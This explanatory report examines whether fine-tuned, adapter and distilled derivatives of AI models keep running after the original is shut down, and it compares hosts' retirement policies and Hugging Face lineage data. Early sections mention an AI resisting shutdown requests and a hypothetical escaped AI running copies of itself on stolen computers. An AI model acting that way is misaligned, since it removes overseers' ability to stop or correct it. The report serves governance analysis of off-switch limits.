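# Fine-tuned and distilled derivatives of AI models after the original is shut down

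## How one model gives rise to others, and what each needs to run

A derivative of an AI model is a model made from it, either by training the original's parameters further or by training a separate model on text the original generated. Derivatives are common in the AI business. Companies let customers adapt a large model to their own documents and house style, and they train small, cheap models on the output of their largest ones. Competitors also train models on that output, sometimes against the seller's terms. When the owner shuts down the original, some derivatives stop and others keep working, depending on what each needs to run. How much that matters depends on how much of the original each one preserves.

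When someone describes a harmful AI system, a common response is to ask why its owner could not just switch it off. The reasoning, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on the international obligation to regulate AI, puts it, is that an AI system is ultimately a machine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that switching off often works, since people can disconnect a model on known infrastructure, revoke its permissions or shut down its hardware. The paper adds that the argument assumes somebody recognises the danger in time, people can reach the components where the dangerous activity takes place, and stopping it does not create a larger hazard.

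The best-known answer to "just switch it off" concerns the AI's own behaviour. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reconstructs it as the claim that it is difficult to design a competent agent that shuts down when asked in a catastrophic situation and does not try to prevent the request. The paper finds that the existing arguments for this claim need substantial extra assumptions. Derivatives make shutdown difficult even without that claim. If customers and competitors keep doing what they already do, other people will be running models made from the original, on machines its owner does not control, by the time the owner tries to shut it down. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that followed a discussion at the British foreign ministry, similarly separates the mechanics of unplugging from the question of motives, and points out that people are liable to replicate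 AI systems because software is so easy to copy. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines an escaped AI running smaller, more efficient copies of itself on stolen computers, whereas people make smaller derivatives because they want them.

A defender of the switch has three things to say back:

1. Derivatives are weaker than the original, so whatever made the original dangerous went away with it.
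2. Derivatives do not share the original's tendencies. A model that learned arithmetic from a deceitful teacher need not be deceitful.
3. Each derivative is a machine too, and somebody can switch off each in turn.

These are empirical claims, and there is some tension between them. If the original was far above the level of capability at which serious harm becomes possible, a derivative can be much weaker and still exceed that level. Some derivatives are no weaker in the abilities that matter. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists improving a model's abilities in a specific domain among the ways in which later developers add risk. The claim of weakness is most plausible for small models trained on a large model's output, but these are also the hardest to find and turn off. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observes in its report on models with widely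 available weights that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where there is an operator to receive a takedown request. A small, weak model may run on a computer that nobody oversees.

### Weights, base models and fine-tunes

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that turn an input, such as a user's question, into an output. Training sets their values using a great many examples, so the weights hold what the model has learned. A developer may keep the weights private and let people use the model only through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. If the developer instead publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight. Anyone can then download and run it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

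Fine-tuning takes an existing model's weights and continues the training on a smaller dataset, such as a law firm's past contracts. The model that supplies the starting weights is called the base model, or the original. Because the base model has already learned language and much else, the extra training is cheap. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* puts its cost at typically less than 1% of the cost of the original training.

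Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. If the base model has weights Φ₀, the fine-tuned model has weights Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ₀. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, each fine-tune is a file of about 350 gigabytes, and a hundred of them take up about 35 terabytes.

The effect of a shutdown depends heavily on who holds that file. With a hosted fine-tune, the customer uploads examples, the provider trains the model on its own servers, and the customer gets a name to use in future requests. The weights never leave the provider. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the provider can therefore detect a customer removing a model's safeguards through the service and revoke that customer's access, whereas nobody can do either with open weights. The same paper warns that a base model can pass safety tests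 and still give rise to fine-tunes that would fail them, and that no mechanism exists for testing those fine-tunes before people use them.

Researchers who count derivatives tend to use a narrow definition. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if it starts from another model's weights and is then trained further, merged with other models, or quantized (stored at lower precision to save space). Sharing an architecture or code does not count. The rule suits a census because developers often declare which weights they started from. But it leaves out every model that learned only from text the original generated, so the counts don't measure distillation.

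### Adapters

Most of the 35 terabytes in the GPT-3 example is repetition, since each fine-tune differs only a little from the base. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the paper that introduced low-rank adaptation, proposed storing only the difference, and storing that in compressed form. A language model's weights come in large matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), and for each matrix W that the method adapts, the new matrix is

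W' = W + BA

Here B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. They share a small dimension, the rank r, which the developer chooses. Training leaves W frozen and changes only B and A.

A W of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 entries. With r = 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so each has 65,536 entries. Together they have 131,072, about 0.8% as many as W. The saving can be much larger in practice, because developers may use a lower rank and adapt only some of the matrices. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, and their adapter was 35 megabytes, or 0.01% of the 350-gigabyte base.

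An adapter cannot run without its base model. For an input vector x, the adapted matrix computes Wx + BAx, where W is the base model's matrix and BAx is a correction to its output. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the base before training, and training then fits B and A to that particular W. Without W, only BA remains, a matrix of rank 16 whose output can vary in at most 16 of 4,096 independent directions. The computation would still run if someone added the same B and A to a different base whose matrices have the same shape, but the corrections would then apply to a matrix they were never fitted to.

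An engineer who has both the base weights and the adapter can also add them once and store the result. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes this merging, which leaves a single updated matrix, as a standard step before deployment. The merged model then runs without a separate copy of the base. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA recovers W, so anyone with the merged file and the adapter can reconstruct the original, apart from rounding, even after it is shut down elsewhere.

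Merging, however, requires W. A customer of a closed model does not have W and so cannot merge a fine-tune, and if the provider does the merge for the customer, the provider keeps the result. Merged fine-tunes in private hands therefore come from open-weight models or leaked weights.

Adapters also give a host a strong reason to serve many customers from one shared base. A hundred GPT-3 adapters and their base take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred separate fine-tunes, and the host can swap adapters while the base stays in memory. If the host removes that base, all hundred fine-tuned models stop running on its service at once.

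### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, without copying the teacher's weights. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body founded by leading AI developers, distinguishes authorised distillation, done inside a company or under a permissive licence, from what it calls adversarial distillation, which often breaks the developer's terms of use. A company that distils its own model can train the student on the teacher's internal probabilities or activations, while an outsider often has only the teacher's text output.

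A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one token, adds it to the text and moves to the next position. An outsider sees the tokens that were drawn, while the company can also see the probabilities.

In sampled-token distillation the student trains on the teacher's finished text, and the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the cross-entropy:

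loss = −(1/N) Σ log q(yₙ | preceding text)

Here yₙ is the token the teacher generated at position n, q is the probability the student gave that token, and N is the number of tokens. The loss is large wherever the student gave the teacher's token a low probability.

In soft-label distillation the student trains on the teacher's whole distribution p. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, which for a single position is

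KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when student and teacher agree exactly, and training averages it over all positions.

Suppose only three tokens are possible. The teacher gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The three terms are 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.236, 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.081 and 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.069, which add up to about 0.085 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). If the student is instead trained only on the teacher's text, its loss at that position is −ln 0.5 = 0.693 when the teacher wrote the first token, 1.204 when it wrote the second and 1.609 when it wrote the third. The average loss, weighted by how often the teacher writes each token, is 0.887. This is the same 0.085 plus 0.802, which measures how unpredictable the teacher's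 output is and doesn't depend on the student.

So on average, training on the teacher's text moves the student in the same direction as training on the teacher's probabilities. Soft labels give the student all three probabilities at each position, while text gives it one token drawn from them, and one time in ten that token is the least likely of the three. An outsider can make up for this by collecting more text, which is why the amount collected matters so much in disputes over distillation. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) notes that providers once commonly returned token probabilities through their APIs and that many have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction. The paper counts queries to the teacher and the supply of good prompts against an attacker's budget, but not filtering the answers or training the student,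 since the attacker does both on its own machines.

Some distillation needs the teacher throughout. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position in that text. (The paper also measures the divergence in reverse, from student to teacher, which gives 0.092 in the three-token example.) Nobody can compute the teacher's probabilities in advance, because they depend on text the student has only just written. If the teacher goes offline halfway through, the training stops.

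In principle, a developer could save soft labels for a fixed body of text before the teacher is shut down, but they take up a lot of storage. The models in Tang and colleagues' main experiments have a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so complete probabilities for a million positions would be about 50 billion numbers, or around 200 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The text itself would take a few megabytes. Partly for this reason, developers often save only the probabilities of the teacher's top few tokens at each position.

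Developers also train on other models' output by accident. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced the ancestry of 15 model families through their technical reports and recorded 2,778 dependencies. It cites Anthropic's report on Claude 4, which describes an early version of the model repeating falsehoods that Claude 3 had made up. The developers concluded that they had accidentally scraped Claude 3's text from the web and trained on it. In 14 of the 15 families, some dependencies led back to a closed model, though this count includes cases in which the closed model only graded benchmark answers and played no part in training. Still, text from closed models does reach developers who don't have the weights.

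### Capability and disposition

A derivative can inherit both capabilities and dispositions from the original model. A capability is something a model can do when it tries or when someone asks. A disposition is something it tends to do, such as refusing certain requests, flattering the user or cheating on a test. A model may be able to write malicious software but reliably refuse to.

Tang and colleagues study subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. Their teachers favour a particular animal. They measure a student's preference by the probability it gives to that animal's name after suitable prompts, and its language ability with a separate test. They also train control students in the same way on data from a teacher without the preference, and count only a preference beyond that of the controls as transfer. Long training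 on number sequences damaged language ability to a similar degree in both groups, but only the students of the biased teachers acquired the preference, a difference that a single score for closeness to the teacher would have hidden.

The distinction also affects how much the claim about tendencies helps a defender of the switch. If people fear what the original does unprompted, such as deceiving its users or breaking into systems, then a derivative without those dispositions is safer. But if they fear what a malicious person could do with the original's help, its most valuable disposition was refusing, and a derivative that lacks it is worse than the original at the same level of skill. Frontier Model Forum asserts that adversarial distillation produces this second kind of derivative, with students that keep strong coding ability "while having learned little, if any, of the safety training"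 of the models they came from. The brief gives no measurements to support this, and the companies behind it sell the models that others distil. The assertion may well be right, and an experiment could test it.

### What each derivative depends on

Hong and colleagues sort dependencies between models partly by whether the later model uses the earlier one once, while it is being made, or keeps using it in real time. Halting the earlier model can cut only a real-time dependency. The table applies this distinction to five kinds of derivative.

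| Derivative | Who holds the weights | Does it need the base to run? | Does further training need the original again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tune | The provider | Yes, if the provider stores it as an adapter. If the provider stores a full copy, it needs only the provider's servers | There is no teacher, but the customer needs the provider's fine-tuning service |
| Adapter on its own | Whoever has the file; the base may be elsewhere | Yes, always | There is no teacher, but training needs the base's weights at every step |
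| Merged fine-tune | Whoever has the file | No, it contains the base | No |
| In-house student | The company that made the teacher | No | Only for new teacher outputs or on-policy training |
| Competitor's student | The competitor | No | Only for new teacher outputs; the competitor can reuse saved ones |

Here, a halt means that the owner stops running and serving the original everywhere it controls, but does not necessarily delete it. Providers retire old models on published schedules, and *When the Model Retires* (2026) records that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of the models it retires. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, treats pulling a model from the market, cutting its power and destroying its files as separate steps. An owner who cuts the power but keeps the files can turn the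 original back on.

Some effects of a halt follow from the definitions alone. Every copy the owner was running stops, as does every hosted fine-tune that exists as an adapter on that base, because an adapter cannot run without its base. The provider accepts no new fine-tuning jobs on the model. The teacher produces no new outputs for others to collect as training data, and any on-policy distillation still in progress stops.

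Halting the original does not affect weights or saved outputs that other people already hold. A competitor's student model keeps running as before. A competitor with a few million stored answers can train another student on them next year, with a better architecture or a larger budget, and the teacher's owner will have no way of noticing. If the original was an open-weight model, the halt accomplishes very little, because outsiders have the original itself and can go on fine-tuning it and training students on its text. Halting a closed model does stop competitors from asking it new questions, including those they would only have thought of after seeing where their students fail.

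In-house students belong to the same company as the original, so that company decides whether they stay available. They don't technically depend on the teacher, so the company might keep selling a small student for years after it withdraws the large model, or it might withdraw both. O'Brien and colleagues list retracting specific fine-tuned instances among the measures a developer can take, and they allow for withdrawing earlier versions along with the current one. Their framework applies only while the developer controls access, and they say most of it is unenforceable for open models. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes legislative text that has a developer consider the disruption from shutting down a model "or particular covered model derivatives", so at least some drafters have recognized that these can be separate decisions.

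The defender's claim that somebody can switch off each derivative in turn is true in one sense for every row of the table, since all of these models run on computers that can be turned off. The rows differ in who would have to act. For hosted fine-tunes and in-house students, it is one company, which keeps a list of its own models. For a competitor's student, it is a rival, perhaps in another country, that may deny having distilled anything. For merged fine-tunes of an open-weight model, it is everyone who has downloaded a copy, and no list of them exists. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that people resist losing what they have come to rely on, and compares shutting down AI systems to trying to shut down every illegal website, or Bitcoin. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how much proliferation would make an off switch infeasible,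 and the answer probably differs for each kind of derivative.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

How many derivatives of each kind exist, and how much of the original each one carries, are empirical questions. Hosting companies' documents describe what a provider commits to do with customers' fine-tunes when it retires the base model, but they cover orderly retirements, and an emergency might go differently. Measurements of open-weight families can show how many descendants a model has and how far they have moved from it, but only if people published them and declared their origin. Cases in which an owner withdrew a model show whether copies stayed in circulation, though each is only one example and the owner may have had reasons unrelated to danger.

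The main sources on distillation by competitors are the companies that say it happened to them and the governments that take an interest. Unlike outsiders, they can see who sent the queries and how many. But they have a commercial or political stake in the account, and query counts don't show what the student learned from the answers. Finding that out takes an experiment that compares the student with a control student, so that a skill or trait can be attributed to the teacher rather than to the training procedure. Most such experiments are small. Tang and colleagues ran their main ones on models of 160 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of GPT-3.

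## What hosts do with customers' fine-tunes when the base model is shut down

Hosted fine-tunes should be the easiest derivatives to shut down, because the company that runs them also holds their weights. The large hosts publish policies on whether they do this when they retire the base model, and the policies differ considerably. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tune on the same day as its base model. Microsoft, which sells access to many of the same OpenAI models through Azure, keeps fine-tunes running for about a year after retiring the base model. Oracle lets customers set up new servers for a fine-tune even after it has retired the base model.

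Hosts use the word "deprecated" in different ways. OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once it has announced a retirement date, and the model keeps working until its "shutdown". Microsoft calls a model "deprecated" when it has closed the model to new customers, but in the API for checking a model's status, "Deprecated" means the model is no longer available. These terms describe which requests a host accepts, not what it does with the weights. OpenAI defines a shut-down model as one that "no longer accepts requests through the standard API", so a model can be shut down in this sense and still be running somewhere.

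### OpenAI

OpenAI publishes shutdown dates for its models and applies the same dates to fine-tuned versions. On 14 January 2027, it will shut down the 2024-08-06 version of GPT-4o, its main general-purpose model of 2024, along with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and every fine-tune that customers have made from these models on OpenAI's own service. Customers can take only their own training examples elsewhere.

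On 4 January 2024, OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models that customers could fine-tune (ada, babbage, curie and davinci), along with the fine-tunes built on them. It had announced the date six months earlier and told customers that they would need to train again on a replacement if they wanted to continue.

OpenAI is giving shorter notice this time. It lists 14 October 2026 as the notice date for GPT-4o, three months before the shutdown, although it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It does not explain the difference, but it may put these models in another category.

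OpenAI is also closing the service on which customers make fine-tunes for themselves, in three steps:

- On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one.
- On 2 July 2026 it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting them from the remaining active customers.

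OpenAI described this as winding down the whole fine-tuning platform, according to an email that a customer quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Existing fine-tunes can keep answering requests. OpenAI writes that it will disable them only when it deprecates the base model. By its own definition, that would be the day it announces the retirement, but its rule about shared shutdown schedules suggests it more likely means the shutdown date.

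OpenAI is ending the creation of new fine-tunes before it stops running existing ones. A customer who trains a GPT-4o fine-tune on 6 January 2027 will be able to use it for only eight days. After 6 January, self-serve customers will be unable to fine-tune any OpenAI model unless the company reopens the service.

A host may not keep exactly to the shutoff dates it publishes. In *With gpt-4o being deprecated*, another thread on the forum, a developer claims that OpenAI has let some fine-tunes run past their official shutoff. The claim is unconfirmed, and the same developer had to guess several end dates because OpenAI had not published them.

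### Microsoft's two phases

Microsoft retires fine-tuned models in two phases, which it calls training and deployment. After training retirement, customers can no longer fine-tune the base model, but they can still deploy and use models they have already fine-tuned. After deployment retirement, requests to those fine-tuned models return errors. Unless Microsoft states otherwise, training retirement comes no earlier than the base model's retirement.

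Microsoft gave these dates in the June 2026 version of its schedule:

| Base model | Base model retires | Training retires | Deployment retires |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024-08-06) | 1 October 2026 | No earlier than 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 October 2026 | No earlier than 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 14 October 2026 | No earlier than 14 April 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
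| o4-mini | 16 October 2026 | No earlier than 16 April 2027 | 16 October 2027 |

The training dates apply only to existing customers. For everyone else, training ends when the base model retires. In every row, existing customers can keep making new fine-tunes for at least six months after the base model retires, and can run them for twelve.

These dates have moved in customers' favour. Microsoft announced at its 2025 developer conference that fine-tunes would outlive their base models. A company blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), then set the end of deployment for GPT-4o fine-tunes at 31 March 2027. By May, Microsoft had pushed the date back another six months, to October. However, Microsoft does not extend a model's retirement date at a customer's request, according to its list of frequently asked questions.

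The blog post also claimed that from April 2026 Microsoft would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. That may have been inaccurate, since OpenAI's later notice lets active customers keep creating fine-tuning jobs until January 2027 and does not exclude those models.

If Microsoft's rules still let Azure customers train new fine-tunes of GPT-4o in March 2027, Microsoft must still have the base model's weights loaded and working then, because fine-tuning needs them. This is true whether Microsoft stores the results as adapters or as full copies. On Azure, "retired" therefore means that customers can no longer call the base model directly, though it may still be running.

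An existing customer who fine-tunes GPT-4o only lightly after its retirement should get a model that behaves much like GPT-4o. Microsoft has no particular reason to prevent this when it retires a model in favor of a better one, though it would have a reason if it had withdrawn the model as dangerous.

### The same GPT-4o on two hosts

Azure and OpenAI both serve the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, on different timetables:

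| Date | On Azure | On OpenAI's own service |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | Standard deployments of the base retire | Base and fine-tunes continue |
| 1 October 2026 | The base retires, according to Microsoft's June schedule | Base and fine-tunes continue |
| 14 January 2027 | Fine-tunes continue, and existing customers can train more | Base and fine-tunes stop |
| 1 April 2027 | Earliest date on which training can end | Already shut down |
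| 1 October 2027 | Fine-tunes stop | Already shut down |

Microsoft automatically moved standard deployments, which serve requests within a single region, to GPT-5.1 on 31 March. Its June schedule still lists the same version of GPT-4o as retiring on 1 October, presumably because customers with other kinds of deployment, such as reserved capacity, kept it for longer. Microsoft does not explain why the two dates differ.

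For most of 2026, therefore, a customer who had lost the plain model in an Azure Standard deployment could still get it from OpenAI. From 14 January 2027, OpenAI will no longer serve GPT-4o or anything its customers made from it. Microsoft's customers will be able to run their fine-tunes for another eight and a half months, and for at least eleven weeks of that time existing customers will be able to make new ones. These dates suggest that the last hosted fine-tunes of GPT-4o will be on Azure, unaffected by OpenAI's shutdown.

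When a company shuts down a model, the shutdown affects hosted fine-tunes only if that company hosts them or if another host decides to shut them down too. OpenAI and Microsoft may have a private agreement about what happens if OpenAI wants a model withdrawn quickly, but their published schedules show only that each company sets its own shutdown dates.

Shutdown dates also vary between hosts for models that haven't been fine-tuned. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. Databricks, a data company that resells other companies' models, gives the same date in its *AI models maintenance policy*, while Microsoft's June schedule lists 6 February 2027. Microsoft scheduled o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to retire on 16 October 2026, eight weeks before OpenAI's date. Microsoft also lists GPT-4.1 as retiring in October 2027 in the version of Azure it runs for the US government, a year later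 than in the ordinary version.

### Google, Oracle and Databricks

Google blocks new access to a Gemini model, including for fine-tuning, one month before the model's retirement date. After the retirement date, requests for the model typically return an error. The page describing this policy gives no rule for fine-tuned models that customers already have.

Customers' accounts suggest that fine-tunes stop working when their base model is shut down. dflorez, a customer on Google's cloud forum, quoted a notice in which Google listed the fine-tuned versions of two Gemini 1.5 models as discontinued alongside the models themselves. Cristobal, in *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, reported that a model tuned from Gemini 2.0 Flash showed an expiry date of 5 February 2026, the base's own discontinuation date at the time. (Google later moved the base's date to 1 June.) The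 forum reply was that the tuned model "remains supported at this time", with no explanation of what would happen afterwards. In a third thread, *Gemini-1.5-flash-001-tuning is not found for API version v1beta*, a user could no longer call tuned models and suspected this was because their base had been removed. Forum posts are thin evidence, but these all point the same way, and the last one, unlike a policy document, describes what a customer found after the base had gone.

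Losing a base model can also end all fine-tuning on a service. When Google deprecated Gemini 1.5 Flash-001 in May 2025, its Gemini API for developers had no tunable model left, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*. Tuning continued on Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses. In 2026 Google added tuning on Vertex AI for two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform the same year.

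Google has also offered customers a way to keep a fine-tune's function without its base. Google's *Method* page for the rebaseTunedModel command describes how to move a tuned model from an old Gemini to a newer one. The command takes the record of the old tuned model and runs a tuning job on the new base. When a customer moves from Gemini 1.0 to 1.5, Google by default puts the result at the same address, so the customer's software keeps working without changes, although the weights behind it now come from the newer model. For a halt, this is much better than Microsoft's arrangement, because the host can drop the old weights and the customer still has a working product.

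It also means that an address can keep working after the old model is gone, so counting surviving models by testing whether customers' services still work would give too high a number. Azure moved Standard deployments of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 in the same way, and Databricks redirected requests for Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro from 26 March to 7 June 2026.

Oracle rents models in two ways. In on-demand mode, customers share Oracle's machines and pay per request, and a retired model becomes unavailable. In dedicated mode, a customer rents its own group of processors, called a cluster, with a minimum commitment of 744 hours (31 days) for hosting. According to Oracle's *On-Demand and Dedicated Modes for OCI Generative AI Models*, a cluster that is already running a retired model continues to run it, but customers can't create new clusters for that model. Fine-tunes, which Oracle calls custom models,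 also keep running on existing clusters, and customers can still create new clusters for them after the base model is retired. Oracle warns that it offers only limited support in these cases and may ask the customer to upgrade.

Oracle gives no end date for hosting a fine-tune after its base model is retired, so the fine-tune could in principle outlive its base by years. But according to Oracle's *Selecting a Fine-Tuning Method in Generative AI*, a customer can host a fine-tuned model on a dedicated cluster "until the base model is retired", which contradicts the longer account. The longer account is more likely to describe Oracle's practice because it deals directly with what happens after retirement, but a customer who read only the other page would expect hosting to end when the base model is retired.

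Databricks' current policy doesn't mention customers' fine-tunes. Once a model retires, any workload using it stops working, but the policy doesn't make clear whether a fine-tune counts as "using it". An earlier version, the *Generative AI models maintenance policy*, covered the company's fine-tuning service, but only the removal of retired models from that service.

Most open-weight models that Databricks retires have two retirement dates, one for customers who pay per request and one for those who reserve capacity. Databricks removed Meta's Llama 2 70B from its pay-per-request service in October 2024 but kept it available on reserved capacity for another sixteen months, until February 2026.

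### Safety retirements and dedicated capacity

Two of the five hosts, OpenAI and Microsoft, reserve the right to retire a model with less notice than usual. OpenAI can shorten its notice periods where safety or compliance concerns require it. Microsoft can make an "emergency retirement with shortened notice" when it finds compliance or security problems in a model. Neither clause mentions fine-tunes.

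The gap is probably harmless for OpenAI, because its general rule ties fine-tunes to the base model's shutdown schedule. If the base model's date moved forward, the fine-tunes' date should move with it.

Microsoft's general rule, by contrast, gives fine-tunes a schedule of their own. In the May 2026 version, training on o4-mini was to end when the base model retired, and deployment of its fine-tunes was to end a year later. If Microsoft had found a security problem in o4-mini and retired it at once under the emergency clause, customers' fine-tunes would have kept running for another year under the fine-tuning rule as written. Microsoft could switch them off the same day, and probably would if the fault were serious, but that would take a separate decision. The fault might well be present in the fine-tunes too, because their weights come mostly from the base model.

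The other hosts' lifecycle pages contain no comparable clause. When setting a retirement date, Databricks considers, among other factors, how popular the model is, whether a suitable replacement is available and how much the model is used in production. When a partner such as OpenAI or Google retires a model at shorter notice than Databricks promises, Databricks tries to give customers the full period by redirecting their requests to a similar model. That would also be reasonable when a model is withdrawn for safety reasons, as long as the similar model did not have the same fault.

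Dedicated capacity is meant to let customers keep using a model past its shutdown date. OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they may be able to buy dedicated capacity for continued access after a shutdown, and refers them to its sales team, but it does not mention whether this extends to fine-tunes. Oracle lets customers request an extension for a model through a support ticket, and its provisions for clusters explicitly cover custom models. A company that halted a model for safety reasons would also have to find and end these private arrangements, though it at least knows who its customers are.

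All of these rules assume an orderly replacement, in which the host gives notice, suggests a successor and lets customers test it. They show what a host intends to do when nothing is wrong with the old model, but not whether, or how quickly, it would cut off customers' fine-tunes if something were. Microsoft's reasons for its extensions suggest that a sudden cutoff would be disruptive. When it first extended support for GPT-4o fine-tunes, Microsoft explained that not every customer could retrain and re-evaluate in the few months left before the base model retired. By February 2026, davevoutila reports, hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In an emergency, they might have no time to retrain and re-evaluate.

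## Counting and tracing the descendants of open-weight models

OpenAI and Microsoft can look up every fine-tune they host. The developer of an open-weight model cannot, because other people fine-tune the model on their own machines. The nearest substitute for a full record is Hugging Face, where many of these people publish their fine-tuned models. Anyone who uploads a model there can fill in a field naming its base model, and researchers have used these entries to draw family trees of models.

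### Family trees from declared parents

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. These records list details such as a model's licence, languages and task. One kind of tag names the model it was fine-tuned from, and others identify the parents of adapters, quantized copies and merged models. The researchers used these tags to link each parent to its children.

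The family of IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 members. The base model has eighteen children, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, and the tree has five generations.

Many families are broad and shallow, with lots of models made directly from one base. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a parent and its fine-tune, 40,922 chains of grandparent, parent and child, and 10,965 chains that also include a great-grandparent. Each fine-tune in this count has a single parent, so about 21% have a declared grandparent and about 6% a great-grandparent. Some lines reach nearly 40 generations when only the first-listed parent of each merged model is followed.

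The study also found a "family resemblance" between related models. The researchers measured this from the text of the models' records and model cards (the descriptive pages that accompany models), not from weights or behaviour. For each pair of models, they compared how often each term appeared, giving more weight to rare terms. Members of one family matched far better than random pairs. Fine-tunes of the same parent matched each other better than they matched the parent, which the researchers attribute to developers changing models in similar ways. Some of that may be an artefact, because the fine-tunes' records all carry a tag naming the parent, while the parent's own record does not. Unless the researchers removed that tag, it would raise the fine-tunes' scores with each other. Two models with the same licence and language tags can also behave very differently, so the resemblance does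 not show how much skill or caution a fine-tune keeps.

Licences matter for a halt because they let an owner set conditions for people who already have the weights. In 14.98% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, or about 48,000, the child has a different licence from its parent. Most of these changes are from companies' own restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to permissive ones. Google requires anyone who passes on a derivative of Gemma to include a copy of the Gemma agreement. Yet when a Gemma model's child has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such condition, so someone who downloads that child has no reason to think Google can set conditions on its use.

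Derivatives tend to be less well documented than their parents. A parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". This makes tracing harder, because the card is the obvious place to look when the parent field is blank. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) found that the card's text named the correct base in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases with the parent field removed. The share is likely to be lower for models whose parent was never declared, because people who leave the field blank probably also write less informative cards.

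### Counts and downloads

By 3 February 2026 the platform held 2,556,240 models. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, found a usable declaration of parentage for 750,495 of them, or about 29%. Where the tags were blank, they tried other fields, such as the line in an adapter's configuration that specifies which base to load. After removing faulty links they had a network of 685,139 models:

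| Kind of model | Number |
|---|---|
| Base models | 61,386 |
| Fine-tunes | 243,502 |
| Adapters | 270,177 |
| Quantized copies | 124,908 |
| Merged models | 14,455 |

(These add up to more than the total, so some models presumably fall into two categories.) Adapters, the largest group, need their base model to run, but anyone who has kept a copy of an open-weight base can still load them.

Wei and colleagues found that 43.7% of the network of models forms a single connected group, which includes Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B. Merged models can connect different families because they have several parents. If Alibaba wanted to halt Qwen1.5-7B and everything made from it, someone would have to decide whether to include a merged model that is 30% Qwen.

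*Economies of Open Intelligence* weights models by downloads, whereas a simple count gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a model with millions of users. Its annotators traced the ancestry of 2,875 popular models, which account for 49.6% of all downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, and consulted papers and code repositories where the platform's records were incomplete. Supervised fine-tunes received 21% of downloads, models with continued pretraining (further training on large amounts of general data) 16%, and quantized copies 4%. These are the three most common ways of deriving a model in a single step, and together they account for 41% of downloads.

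The study also reports that 7% of downloads go to models derived two or more times. This is hard to reconcile with its breakdown of the second round, which totals 16%, with 7% for further pretraining, 5% for parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which includes adapters) and 4% for ordinary fine-tuning. The first 7% may refer to rounds after the second. If so, models derived at least twice receive more than double that share of downloads.

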